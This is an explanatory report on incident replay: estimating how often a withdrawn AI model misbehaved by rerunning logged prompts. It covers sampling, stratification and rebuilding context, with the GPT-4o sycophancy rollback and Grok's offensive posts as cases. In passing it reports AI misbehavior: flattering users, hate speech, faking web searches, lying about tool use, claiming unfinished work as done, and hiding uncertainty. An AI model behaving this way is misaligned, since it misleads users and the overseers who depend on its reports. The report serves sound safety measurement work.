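# Replaying logged prompts through a withdrawn AI model to estimate how often an incident occurred

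## What replaying an incident means and what number it gives

Incident replay is a way to estimate how often an AI model misbehaved while people were using it. The developer runs the prompts that the model received through the same model again and counts how many of the new answers show the harmful behavior. Developers use it after withdrawing a model, when staff, customers or regulators want to know how large the problem was.

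A language model produces text one fragment at a time, and its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training sets. A model version is one particular set of weights. Developers keep training and usually keep the product's name, so one assistant may run on several versions within a year. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. Editing it changes the model's behavior without any new training. A log is the service's record of users' messages, the time, the version that replied, and usually the model's answers. In a rollback, the developer withdraws a version and returns users to an earlier one.

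### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such rollback. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Staff watched usage and user feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model's behavior fell short of expectations. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they started the full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

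The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before launch, the company's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off.

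OpenAI published very little about how widespread the behavior was. Neither that account nor the shorter statement before it, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives the number or share of answers that were sycophantic. The shorter statement mentions 500 million weekly users, but that figure covers all of ChatGPT and can't be used to work out how many people received a sycophantic answer. OpenAI also acknowledged that no evaluation in its release process tracked sycophancy, so it had no ready-made measure of the rate at launch. It may have calculated the rate later without publishing it.

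The dates also show that the incident must be defined carefully before its frequency can be estimated. From Sunday night until the rollback finished, the same weights ran under a changed system prompt. A single rate for the whole episode would average over two different behaviors, and on the days of release and rollback some users were talking to another version. This report therefore uses "faulty version" to mean the model version together with the settings and instructions that produced the harmful behavior, and "exposure window" to mean the period in which the faulty version served users. The GPT-4o episode therefore contains two faulty versions with adjoining exposure windows.

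### From the log to a rate

A turn is one answer by the model. The prefix of a turn is the conversation before that answer, including the user message being answered, so the prefix of a fifth answer contains five user messages and four earlier answers. To replay a turn, the developer feeds its prefix to a model and collects a new answer. A grader, which may be a person or another model, then labels whether the new answer shows the harmful behavior.

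The new answer will usually differ from the old one because the service normally picks each next fragment of text at random, in proportion to probabilities the language model assigns. The same prefix can therefore produce a harmful answer on one run and a harmless one on the next. A prompt's per-prompt failure probability is the chance that running it once through the faulty version, in its full context, produces the behavior. In most incidents, this probability is presumably close to zero for most prompts, but it may be large for a few.

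In a hypothetical incident, a developer updates its chat assistant, and the new version sometimes tells users that they can stop taking a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor. The faulty version serves 40 million turns before the developer rolls it back. The developer then draws 200,000 prefixes at random from the log of the exposure window, runs each once through the faulty version and passes the answers to a grader, which flags 24. The replayed rate, the share of replayed turns that show the behavior, is 24 in 200,000, or 12 per 100,000 turns. Each replayed prefix represents 200 served turns (40 million divided by 200,000), so the estimate for the whole window is 24 × 200 = 4,800 harmful answers.

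That multiplication is valid only if the prefixes are a fair sample, the replay setup behaves like the live system and the grader labels correctly. The result also depends on chance, since a second draw of 200,000 prefixes could easily have produced 19 flags or 29. Even without these sources of error, 4,800 would not be a count of incidents that actually happened.

### Realized count and expected count

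The realized count is the number of harmful answers that users actually received. Replay estimates the expected count, which is the sum of the per-prompt failure probabilities over every prompt in the exposure window.

If three prompts have failure probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected count is 0.8. The realized count must be a whole number from 0 to 3, and it is 0 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Replaying these prompts thousands of times would give an estimate very near 0.8 but would not show whether any user had received a harmful answer.

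When the expected count is large, the realized count is likely to be close to it in relative terms. Let pᵢ be the failure probability of prompt i. The expected count is Σpᵢ, and the variance of the realized count around it is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most Σpᵢ. With an expected count of 4,800, the standard deviation is therefore at most √4,800, or about 69. The realized count in the invented incident would very probably be within 140, or about 3 percent, of the expected count, so a developer who reports "about 4,800" is not misleading anyone about the total. For a rare and severe behavior, the expected count might be only 4. The standard deviation can then be as high as 2, and realized counts of 1 or 7 would not be surprising. In such cases people usually want to know the realized count, and replay gives only a rough estimate of it.

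The gap remains for individual users at any scale. If the replay flags a new answer to a user's prompt, that user may not have received a harmful answer at the time. With a perfect grader and a faithful setup, the probability that they did, averaged over flagged prompts, is Σpᵢ² / Σpᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the model answers prompt i harmfully. The numerator is the expected number of prompts that fail both live and in replay. The ratio depends on how the failures are spread over the prompts, and the 24 flags are compatible with very different spreads.

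If each of the 40 million prompts had a failure probability of 0.00012, the chance that a flagged user had originally received a harmful answer would also be 0.00012, and almost certainly none of the 24 would have. If instead 9,600 prompts each had a failure probability of one half and the rest had none, the sample of 200,000 would contain about 48 of those prompts, and the replay would flag about 24 of them. About 12 of the flagged users would have originally received a harmful answer, as would about 12 users in the sample whom the replay did not flag. Both cases give a rate of 12 per 100,000 and a total of 4,800, but a developer that used the flagged list to send out warnings would be wrong about nearly everyone on it in the first case and about half in the second.

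Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) made the same distinction in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, a study of ad placement on Microsoft's Bing search engine. They considered only averages over a distribution, noting that these avoid the difficulties of claims about what would have happened in a single case. A replayed rate is such an average, so a developer who wants to contact the affected users has to find them in the stored answers.

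### When to grade the stored answers instead

If the log kept the model's answers, the developer should normally grade those instead of replaying the prompts. Grading 200,000 stored answers, drawn at random from the exposure window, gives an estimate of the field rate, the share of turns served to users that showed the behavior. The sampling error is about the same as that of a single-pass replay of equal size, but the developer doesn't need to rebuild the model, and differences between the replay setup and the live service can't distort the estimate. If the developer can afford to grade all 40 million answers, doing so gives the realized count, apart from the grader's mistakes, and identifies the conversations in which the harm occurred.

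OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, estimates before a model's release how often it will misbehave, then checks the estimate against real traffic scored by the same graders after release. In an incident, the real traffic already exists. If the model's original answers are on file, the developer can grade them directly instead of replaying the prompts to estimate how often the incident occurred.

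Often, though, the answers are not on file. A service may delete answers sooner than prompts, or never store them. It may also keep the visible answer and discard the model's reasoning, the working text that many recent models write before they reply. A grader who sees only the final answer may then be unable to detect fabricated facts, a category Williams and colleagues track in which the model presents something as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. A replay produces new reasoning along with the new answer. But a prefix includes the model's earlier answers, so a log without answers has complete prefixes only for the opening turn of each conversation, and a replay restricted to those turns will miss any behavior that builds up over a long exchange.

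Replay also helps when the behavior is too rare to measure well from the log, which holds only one answer per prompt. Suppose the developer in the invented incident had caught the fault early, after 50,000 turns. At a rate of 12 per 100,000, the expected count would be 6, but grading every stored answer might turn up 3 or 10. That would settle how many times the behavior occurred, but it would be a poor guide to how dangerous the version was. The developer needs to know that to judge how much harm a slower response would have caused. Running each of the 50,000 prompts 20 times would give a million answers and about 120 expected flags, which would allow a much more precise estimate of the rate.

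Replaying a sample of prompts once each detects rare behavior no better than grading the same number of stored answers, so the gain comes entirely from the extra runs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the forecasting work, states that in its experiments the approach cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

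Replay can also estimate what a different version of the model would have done, such as whether the previous version would have given the same medical advice to the same people, or whether the proposed fix would have prevented it. Logs don't contain this information, because the other version never received those prompts. The developer can run the same prefixes through that version and compare the two rates. This is the strongest reason to build a replay system even where logging is thorough. A developer with thorough logs can also replay the faulty version and check the result against the stored answers.

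### Where the method comes from

Software engineers have long recorded the inputs of running systems to replay them later, a technique called *capture and replay*. *Mimicking Production Behavior with Generated Mocks* (2022) lists its uses as reproducing crashes and failures from the field, debugging them offline and trying out candidate patches. It also notes that these techniques do not generate an explicit oracle, a rule that decides whether an output is right. This hardly matters for a crash, but someone has to supply the rule for a chat answer, and in incident replay the grader does this.

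Engineers faced random outputs in ordinary software before they faced them in language models. *Diffy* (2015), a testing tool from Twitter (now X), sends each request to three running copies of a service, one with the new code and two with the same old code. Any disagreement between the two old copies must be noise. Because a single mismatch could also be noise, the tool compares how often the new copy disagrees with an old one and how often the old copies disagree with each other, across all requests. Incident replay follows the same principle by reporting a rate rather than judging single prompts.

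More recently, *FIRE* (2026) describes a platform that records between one in 100,000 and one in 14,800 eligible requests and sends the same recordings to a changed and an unchanged system. It calls replay an approximation that preserves the contents of requests but loses, among other things, the causal order of user sessions. In a chat service, this means the user messages in a replayed prefix stay as they were, whereas a live user would react to what the model has just written.

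The other origin of this approach is in recommendation and advertising, where companies wanted to know how a new algorithm would have done on last month's visitors. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, used logs from the Yahoo! front page that recorded each visitor, the article displayed and whether the visitor clicked. The logs don't show whether a visitor would have clicked a different article, so the researchers kept only the entries where the new algorithm picked the article the visitor had seen. They proved that this gives an unbiased estimate provided that the logged articles were chosen uniformly at random. With K articles to choose from, only one entry in K is kept on average.

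In incident replay, the developer can use every prefix because the label does not come from the user. The grader reads the new answer and labels it, whatever the log contains. According to Bottou and colleagues, estimating any result by replay requires knowing every functional dependency on every causal path from the point where the system changes to the point of measurement. They contrast an image classifier, whose errors anyone can recompute from a labeled data set, with a medical trial, where nobody knows how a given patient would have responded to the other treatment.

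In the invented incident, only a few steps lead from the faulty version to the grader's label, and the developer controls all of them. There are more steps between an answer and what the user then did with the medicine, and they are unknown. The figure of 4,800 therefore refers to harmful answers, and replaying prompts does not help estimate how many people stopped their treatment.

Some systems rerun the parts of a past event that code can reproduce and use a model to predict the rest. Bayir, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Genie*, rebuilt the inputs of past Bing ad auctions from event logs and ran them through the live system's code with altered settings. They trained a model to predict visitors' clicks, which no code could reproduce. When the paper was written, Microsoft was running more than 10,000 such jobs a year.

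The closest published work to incident replay is by Williams and colleagues, who cite Bottou's work as a precedent. They take prefixes from an earlier model's conversations and regenerate the next answer with a model that is about to launch. OpenAI reports that their forecasts had a median error of about a factor of 1.5. The method is meant to predict what a new model will do, so using it to estimate the size of a past incident is an inference. A brief search found no incident report in which a developer estimated the extent of a past failure by replaying logged prompts. This is weak evidence that none exists, since companies may do this work without publishing the results, but it means that nobody outside those companies can yet compare a replayed estimate of a real incident with the actual count.

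## Choosing which logged prompts to replay

A rate measured by replay describes only the replayed prompts. To estimate how often the faulty version misbehaved in deployment, the developer needs to know which of the turns that version served could enter the sample and how likely each was to be selected.

### The list of eligible turns

The *sampling frame*, the list from which the sample is drawn, should have one entry for every answer the faulty version gave. Versions overlap during a release and a rollback, so the developer has to filter by the version recorded in the log, not by date alone. If the faulty version answered the same message twice because the user asked for a second answer, the list needs two entries. Duplicate prompts should also stay, though data teams often delete them when cleaning chat logs, because each one gave the model another chance to answer harmfully.

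Williams and colleagues sample uniformly from eligible user turns. Sampling conversations instead can badly bias the estimate when conversations differ in length. In the invented incident, suppose that 30 million of the 40 million turns belong to 15 million short conversations of two turns each. The other 10 million belong to 200,000 long conversations of 50 turns each, and all 4,800 expected harmful answers fall in the long ones. The rate is 48 per 100,000 turns in long conversations and 12 per 100,000 overall. A developer who picks conversations at random and replays one turn from each will pick a long one only 1.3 percent of the time and estimate about 0.6 per 100,000, roughly a twentieth of the true rate. Weighting each replay by the number of turns in its conversation corrects this, but picking turns directly is simpler.

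The sample should also cover the whole exposure window. To measure GPT-5.4 after its release, Williams and colleagues used traffic from the second and third weeks. That suits a study of a model's ordinary behavior but would miss an incident that began on launch day. They also found that for the median category of misbehavior, the weekly rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one deployment and the next. System prompts changed during the deployments, which complicates that comparison, but the finding is still a reason not to let one convenient week represent the others.

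### What the exclusions leave out

A developer can rarely replay every prompt it would ideally include. For their ChatGPT experiments, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They excluded Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history, and traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise (the product for companies), the API (which other businesses use to build the model into their own software) and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent). They also had to drop conversations with file attachments because of technical limits in their pipeline. They state that their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

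The same exclusions could badly distort an estimate of how often the medication incident occurred. A patient who uploads a photo of a prescription label falls in the attachments group, where questions about medicines may be especially common. Someone who wants to discuss an illness privately may open a temporary chat or have switched off data sharing. A health app reaches the model through the API, and its system prompt might suppress or encourage the behavior. Excluding employees probably improves the estimate of harm to the public, though, because staff who heard about the fault would have tried to provoke it.

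If s is the share of served turns that are eligible, the field rate is s × (rate among eligible turns) + (1 − s) × (rate among excluded turns). Replay measures only the rate among eligible turns. Suppose 24 million of the 40 million turns are eligible and the replayed rate is 12 per 100,000, which gives 2,880 harmful answers. Applying that rate to all 40 million turns gives 4,800, but this assumes that the excluded 16 million failed at the same rate. If they never failed, the total is 2,880. If they failed three times as often, they added 5,760 and the total is 8,640.

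Replaying more eligible turns does not narrow that range. The developer can at least count the excluded turns by product and report those counts next to the estimate for the eligible turns. It should also make a new list of exclusions, because its agreements with users and customers may allow some data to be used in an incident investigation but not in research.

### Uniform sampling

In a uniform sample, every eligible turn has the same chance of selection, so the share of replays that the grader flags is the estimated incident rate. When the grader flags k answers, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance) is about √k flags. With 24 flags, the standard error is 4.9 flags. Each replay represents 200 served turns, so this equals about 980 harmful answers, or 20 percent of the estimate of 4,800. Reducing the standard error to 10 percent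 of the estimate would take about 100 flags, and therefore about 833,000 replays.

The same uniform sample can be used to study every behavior. Williams and colleagues measured 20 categories of misbehavior on the same replayed conversations and also searched them for problems that nobody had yet named. Staff may know about only one of several faults after a rollback, which is a good reason to replay a uniform sample first. Uniform sampling works poorly for very rare events, though, because a sample of practical size may contain none of them.

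### Why replaying reported failures misleads

After an incident, the easiest prompts to find are the ones that users complained about. Replaying them gives the wrong rate because each has already produced the behavior once.

Let p be the per-prompt failure probability of a prompt drawn at random from the exposure window, and write E[p] for the average of p over all prompts, which is the rate that the developer wants. Among prompts that failed once in the field, the average replay failure rate is E[p²] / E[p]. The same ratio gave the chance that a user whose prompt fails in replay had originally received a harmful answer, and it works in both directions because the live run and the replay have the same probability p and are otherwise independent. It exceeds E[p] by

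E[p²] / E[p] − E[p] = Var(p) / E[p],

where Var(p) is the variance of p across prompts. The excess is zero only if every prompt has the same failure probability, and it grows as the failures concentrate in fewer prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 2,000 fails 24 percent of the time and the rest never fail. Then E[p] is 0.24 / 2,000, or 0.012 percent, which is the rate in the invented incident. E[p²] is 0.24² / 2,000, and dividing it by E[p] gives 0.24. The reported prompts therefore fail again 24 percent of the time when replayed, which is 2,000 times the field rate.

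No fixed correction factor can solve this problem. If only one prompt in 200,000 were susceptible, the reported prompts would still fail 24 percent of the time, but the expected number of harmful answers in the 40 million turns would be about 48 instead of 4,800. Replaying reported failures measures how often susceptible prompts trigger the behavior, not how many such prompts there are. It also leaves out most of the susceptible prompts. If one prompt in 2,000 is susceptible, the window contains 20,000 of them, and about 15,200 got a harmless answer the first time. If the developer reran the whole window, those 15,200 would produce about three quarters of the new failures.

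Failures probably do concentrate in this way. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) treats each query as having its own probability of eliciting a behavior, and finds that risk often concentrates in the queries with the highest probabilities. Even jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) that appear not to work produce some harmful answers if someone runs them often enough.

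OpenAI's evaluations show how far results on such prompts can differ from production rates. The company's safety reports include tests called Challenging Prompts, made of production prompts that had previously drawn misbehavior from a model. Williams and colleagues list GPT-5.4's results on these tests beside its production rates. The model gave unsafe answers to 16.9 percent of the prompts about violence and 6.7 percent of those about sexual content. In production, the rates were 13.7 and 110.2 per 100,000 turns, lower by factors of about 1,200 and 60, and sexual content had the higher rate. On non-violent wrongdoing, the model gave no unsafe answers to the challenging prompts but misbehaved in 11.4 of every 100,000 production turns. The challenging prompts had drawn misbehavior from earlier models, not necessarily GPT-5.4, so this comparison is less exact than the derivation above, and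 differences in grading may account for some of the gap.

The researchers also tried to convert the test scores into production rates by fitting a curve for each category to the results of three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, the curve predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, compared with 12.0 from regenerating answers to a uniform sample of prompts. The uniform sample gave the better estimate in six of nine categories. The statistical test narrowly favored it, but the team had corrected an error in the curve-fitting after seeing the outcomes, so they do not count the result as confirmatory. The uniform sample had a clearer advantage in predicting the direction of change. Among 13 cases where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12, compared with seven for the challenging prompts.

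Complaints add a further distortion, because users don't report every failure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, estimates how much prohibited content its users see. According to the paper, some users don't report prohibited content they were looking for, and the measured share of prohibited content correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. In the medication incident, a user who wanted to stop taking a drug may have been pleased with the harmful answer and not reported it.

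Reported failures are still worth replaying to check that the rebuilt model can reproduce the fault. But they are a bad test of a repair if the developer compares the result with the original failures. Every reported prompt failed once by definition, so a repaired version that fails on 24 percent of them appears to have cut the rate from 100 percent, even though the faulty version would also have failed on 24 percent when replayed.

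### Stratified sampling and the weights that undo it

The developer can concentrate on risky prompts without biasing the estimate if it also samples the others and records each group's sampling rate. In *stratified sampling*, the developer divides the frame into groups, or strata, samples each at its own rate, and multiplies each group's flags by a weight, which is the number of served turns that one replay in that group represents. Williams and colleagues list this approach as future work for estimating rare failures.

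In the invented incident, the developer runs a lightweight classifier over all 40 million prefixes to find conversations about medication, and it marks 1 percent as risky. The developer replays 100,000 turns from each group, for the same total of 200,000 as before. The grader flags 900 answers in the risky group and 3 in the other.

| | Risky group | Low-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Turns served | 400,000 | 39,600,000 |
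| Turns replayed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Answers flagged | 900 | 3 |
| Weight (turns served per replay) | 4 | 396 |
| Estimated harmful answers | 3,600 | 1,188 |
| Standard error | 120 | 686 |

The two estimates add up to about 4,790 harmful answers, close to the 4,800 from the uniform sample. Without the weights, the developer would have divided 903 flags by 200,000 replays and overstated the rate by a factor of 38. The standard error of the total is √(120² + 686²), or about 700, compared with 980 for the uniform sample. A uniform sample would need about 396,000 replays, roughly twice as many, to reach the same standard error.

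Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the three low-risk flags. Each one represents 396 harmful answers, so one flag more or less changes the total about as much as 100 flags in the risky group. With only three flags, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, or about 250 to 3,470 harmful answers after weighting. The total could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 3,850 to 7,070, a lopsided range that "4,790 plus or minus 700" doesn't show. A single grading mistake in this group also changes the total by 396, so a person should check every low-risk flag.

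The developer should therefore run most of its replays on the low-risk group, even though most of those replays won't produce a failure. The standard error is smallest when the number of replays in each group is proportional to N√(r(1 − r)), where N is the number of turns served in the group and r is its failure rate. Here that is about 30,000 replays in the risky group and 170,000 in the other, which cuts the standard error to about 570. The developer won't know the failure rates in advance, but it can estimate them roughly with a small pilot replay.

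It can also widen the risky group. Suppose the classifier marked 5 percent of turns instead of 1 percent and caught two thirds of the failures it had been missing. Even with replays split equally, the standard error would fall to about 490. For this purpose, a classifier with many false alarms is better than one that misses failures, because false alarms require some extra replays, while each missed failure that is sampled adds hundreds of answers to the estimate.

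Developers already run classifiers of this kind. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall (they find most of the relevant content) in domains such as biology and self-harm. A slower reasoning model then reviews what they select. This system is meant to catch violations. Estimating how often violations occur also requires sampling the content that the classifiers don't select. If the developer in the invented incident had replayed only the risky group, it would have reported 3,600 harmful answers and missed a quarter of the estimated total.

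A weak signal isn't worth stratifying on. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that conversations in which the user's mood deteriorates are roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. This signal may help reviewers find problems, but stratifying on a twofold difference reduces the standard error by at most about 1.5 percent, however the developer allocates its replays. The classifier in the worked example, by contrast, separates groups whose failure rates differ by a factor of 300.

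The developer must also fix the groups before it sees any flags. If staff looked at the three low-risk flags, decided they were obviously about medication and moved them to the risky group, each would count for 4 answers instead of 396. The estimate would drop to about 3,610, even though the low-risk group might still contain many similar prompts that the sample missed. The developer can use the three prompts to improve the classifier, but it then needs to draw a new sample.

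### Skewed sampling at Pinterest and OpenAI

Dobi and colleagues have run a version of this design every day for over a year to estimate the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. Pinterest's enforcement models give each item a risk score, and the system samples items with a probability that rises with both the score and the number of views. If a newer item lacks a score, the system assigns it a typical one so that it can still be sampled. A small constant in the formula gives even the lowest-scoring items a chance of selection. A language model then labels each sampled item against the written policy. The estimate weights each item by the inverse of its selection probability, which has the same effect as the weights of 4 and 396 above, except that each item has its own weight.

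In three policy areas, using risk scores to choose the sample raised the share of items that broke the rules by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8, compared with sampling by views alone. The underlying prevalence is confidential, so nobody outside Pinterest can check the estimates against an independent count. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the area, the researchers can detect week-to-week changes of 5 to 6.5 percent.

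Their experience also supports the warning about the low-risk flags. They report that when violations are very rare, a few heavily weighted items can sway the daily estimate, so they have people check every sampled item. When they replace the model that supplies the scores, they run the old and new versions side by side and expect the estimates to agree within sampling error. A developer could test its incident estimate the same way by drawing a second sample with a different classifier.

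The *effective sample size* on Pinterest's dashboards would be misleading in incident work. It is (Σa)² / Σa², where a is the weight of each sampled item, so it shrinks as the weights become more uneven, but it takes no account of where the failures are. The 200,000 replays in the stratified design above gave an estimate about as precise as a uniform sample twice that size would, because nearly all the flags in the invented incident carry the small weight. The formula gives an effective sample size of only about 102,000. The developer should instead judge the design by the standard error of the estimated count.

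Pinterest labels existing items instead of regenerating them, so its results support the sampling step of incident replay but don't test the replay step.

OpenAI has announced a related method named LASER, for Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively. Its one-sentence description is that LASER combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data for safety evaluation. A logistic classifier is a simple statistical model that outputs a probability, and embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Judging only by the name, LASER may be a loop in which a reasoning model labels some conversations and a classifier learns from those labels which conversations to examine next.

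Finding high-value data doesn't by itself measure a rate, and the description doesn't mention sampling weights. A developer using such a loop to estimate an incident's rate would have to record each turn's chance of selection in every round. It would be simpler to train the classifier with the loop, then freeze the classifier and draw a new stratified sample for the estimate.

### When the logs are gone or out of reach

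If the developer has deleted the logs from the exposure window but kept those from the weeks before or after, it can replay prefixes from those weeks. This can introduce *prefix shift*, the difference that arises when the replayed prompts are not a fair sample of those the faulty version received. An outside investigator, such as a regulator or an academic, usually has no private logs and must find a public substitute, such as WildChat, which OpenAI has tested against its own production data.

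WildChat is a set of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT models through a public website, and users agreed to the release of their anonymized chats. For each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations, regenerated the final answer and graded it. They compared the resulting rates with production rates after release and expressed each error as the larger rate divided by the smaller. The mean error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with prefixes from recent production traffic. Most categories had average errors below three. The WildChat rates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a category 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

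*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.65. The test also covered calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This fault first appeared with GPT-5.1, which showed it on WildChat prompts at about the rate seen in production. Old conversations with other models can therefore trigger a failure that only newer models show.

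The errors in this larger test were widely spread, however, with 95 percent of the predictions falling within about a factor of 11 of the production rate. If an investigator replayed WildChat prompts in the medication incident and got 12 harmful answers per 100,000, a factor of 2.44 either way would put the total between about 2,000 and 11,700 harmful answers, while a factor of 11 would put it between about 440 and 53,000. Sample size also limits which behaviors a replay is likely to detect. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a behavior must occur about 3 times per 100,000 answers for a sample of 100,000 to have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one case.

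WildChat did worst on the six categories that the researchers considered closest to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out long tasks. These include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the other categories. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. A few very large errors may have inflated the ratio, so the direction of the finding is more reliable than its size. The comparison used ChatGPT traffic, which contains far fewer agentic conversations than Codex traffic, so it doesn't show how well WildChat would stand in for a coding agent's traffic.

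The dataset's many short conversations help explain the weakness. About 67 percent of the sampled conversations had two user turns or fewer, and 3 percent were only a greeting. WildChat would therefore be a poor choice for investigating a fault that builds up over a long conversation.

Outside investigators usually can't see the model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the mean error on misalignment categories rose from 3.6 to 4.0. Williams and colleagues tested fewer models and saw a rise from 2.5 to 3.1 that was not statistically significant. The error roughly tripled for one category, concealed uncertainty, in which the model presents doubtful information as certain.

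Public prompts may be better suited to ranking models than to estimating rates. Sheahan and Carroll sampled answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each answer was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the WildChat results may reflect a general tendency that extends to high-stakes misbehavior, or that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary failures. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models, though a second OpenAI judge produced almost the same order.

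After an incident, an outside investigator could use such a ranking to check whether the faulty version was worse than its predecessor, if someone can still run both. To estimate the number of harmful answers, the investigator would do better to ask the developer to draw a stratified sample of the prompts logged during the incident, using an agreed design, and release only the counts and weights. This would keep the conversations private and let the investigator recompute the estimate.

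## Rebuilding the withdrawn model and the context it ran in

A logged prompt is only part of the model's input. The service adds other text to each message, such as the system prompt, the date and notes about the user, and runs the model with particular settings. To replay the sampled prompts, the developer has to rebuild all of this as it was during the exposure window. A mistake in any part can produce a rate for a different system from the one people used.

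### Grok's offensive posts in July 2025

Grok is the language model of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of the social network X can summon it by typing "@grok" in a post. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without any prompting. xAI later explained the failure in a statement. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the statement at length, and a third-party web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces it.

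According to the statement, xAI updated code upstream of the bot at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, and the update added eleven outdated instructions to the model's input. Staff noticed the posts the next morning and ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. They traced the behavior to three of the lines: a description of Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, an instruction to reflect a post's tone and context, and a line that began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI concluded that these lines made Grok prioritize engaging the user over its core values and reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech. It disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM on July 8, about 16 hours after the update.

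xAI therefore places the cause in instructions added by code around the model. It describes the root cause as independent of the underlying language model and says that no other service running on Grok models was affected.

The outside evidence fits this account but doesn't confirm it. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison noted that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of xAI's published system prompts. This could be because separate code added the line or because the published history is incomplete, and Willison called xAI's manual process for updating it inadequate. Fortune (2025), citing Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI, reported that xAI had also edited Grok's ordinary system prompt that Monday, telling the model to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from well-substantiated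 "politically incorrect" claims. The case for blaming the appended lines alone therefore depends on xAI's own experiments, and the company's statement gives no figures for them.

If xAI's account is right, a replay with the ordinary system prompt would have missed the incident. Even with the correct weights, the correct threads and the official prompt for that day, Grok would probably have behaved much as it did before the update, and the low replayed rate would have made the offensive posts look like flukes. A replay that included the appended lines but only the last post of each thread would also have underestimated the rate, because the lines caused much of the harm by making Grok echo earlier posts in the thread.

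After deleting the instructions, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the offensive replies, to confirm that the problem was gone. Because that test replayed known failures, it can't show how often the bot failed over the 16 hours.

### What shaped the original answer

The best source for a replay is a stored copy of the full input exactly as it reached the model. If the log holds only the visible conversation, the developer has to recover the rest of the input separately.

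The replay must use the same weights that served users, compressed the same way if the service compressed them for speed. If the developer has deleted those weights, it can't replay the incident, because a neighboring version may lack the fault or show it at a different rate. The replay also needs the original *chat template*, the fixed layout that joins the system prompt and the messages into one text and marks who wrote each part. The template is usually stored with the weights or in the serving code. With the wrong template, the model may treat the conversation as ordinary text to continue, and its trained refusals may weaken.

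Deployment records should show which system prompt ran at what time, so the developer can use the log's timestamps to match each turn to its prompt. In the GPT-4o episode, using the prompt that OpenAI introduced on Sunday night for every turn would understate how often the incident occurred before then. The developer also has to look for code that adds text after the official prompt, as it did in the Grok case.

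Many system prompts include the current date, which the developer can restore from the timestamp and the user's time zone. Suppose a user in the invented medication incident wrote on May 10 that she had started a drug on May 1. If the replay runs in October with October's date, the prompt will imply she has taken the drug for five months instead of nine days, which alone could change the model's advice about stopping.

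*User memory* is the notes a service keeps about a person from earlier conversations, and *custom instructions* are standing requests the user has written. Both change over time, so the developer needs the versions in use at the logged turn. Without them, the replayed prompt could omit that a user has a heart condition, for example, or has asked for short answers without warnings. Using today's versions can be worse than leaving them out, because a user may have told the assistant after the incident that its advice was dangerous, and the replayed prompt would then include that warning.

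Some services look up web pages or files and add them to the prompt before the model runs. The developer should replay the stored copies, because a new search may return corrected pages or news reports about the incident. Results that the model requests through tools are harder to restore.

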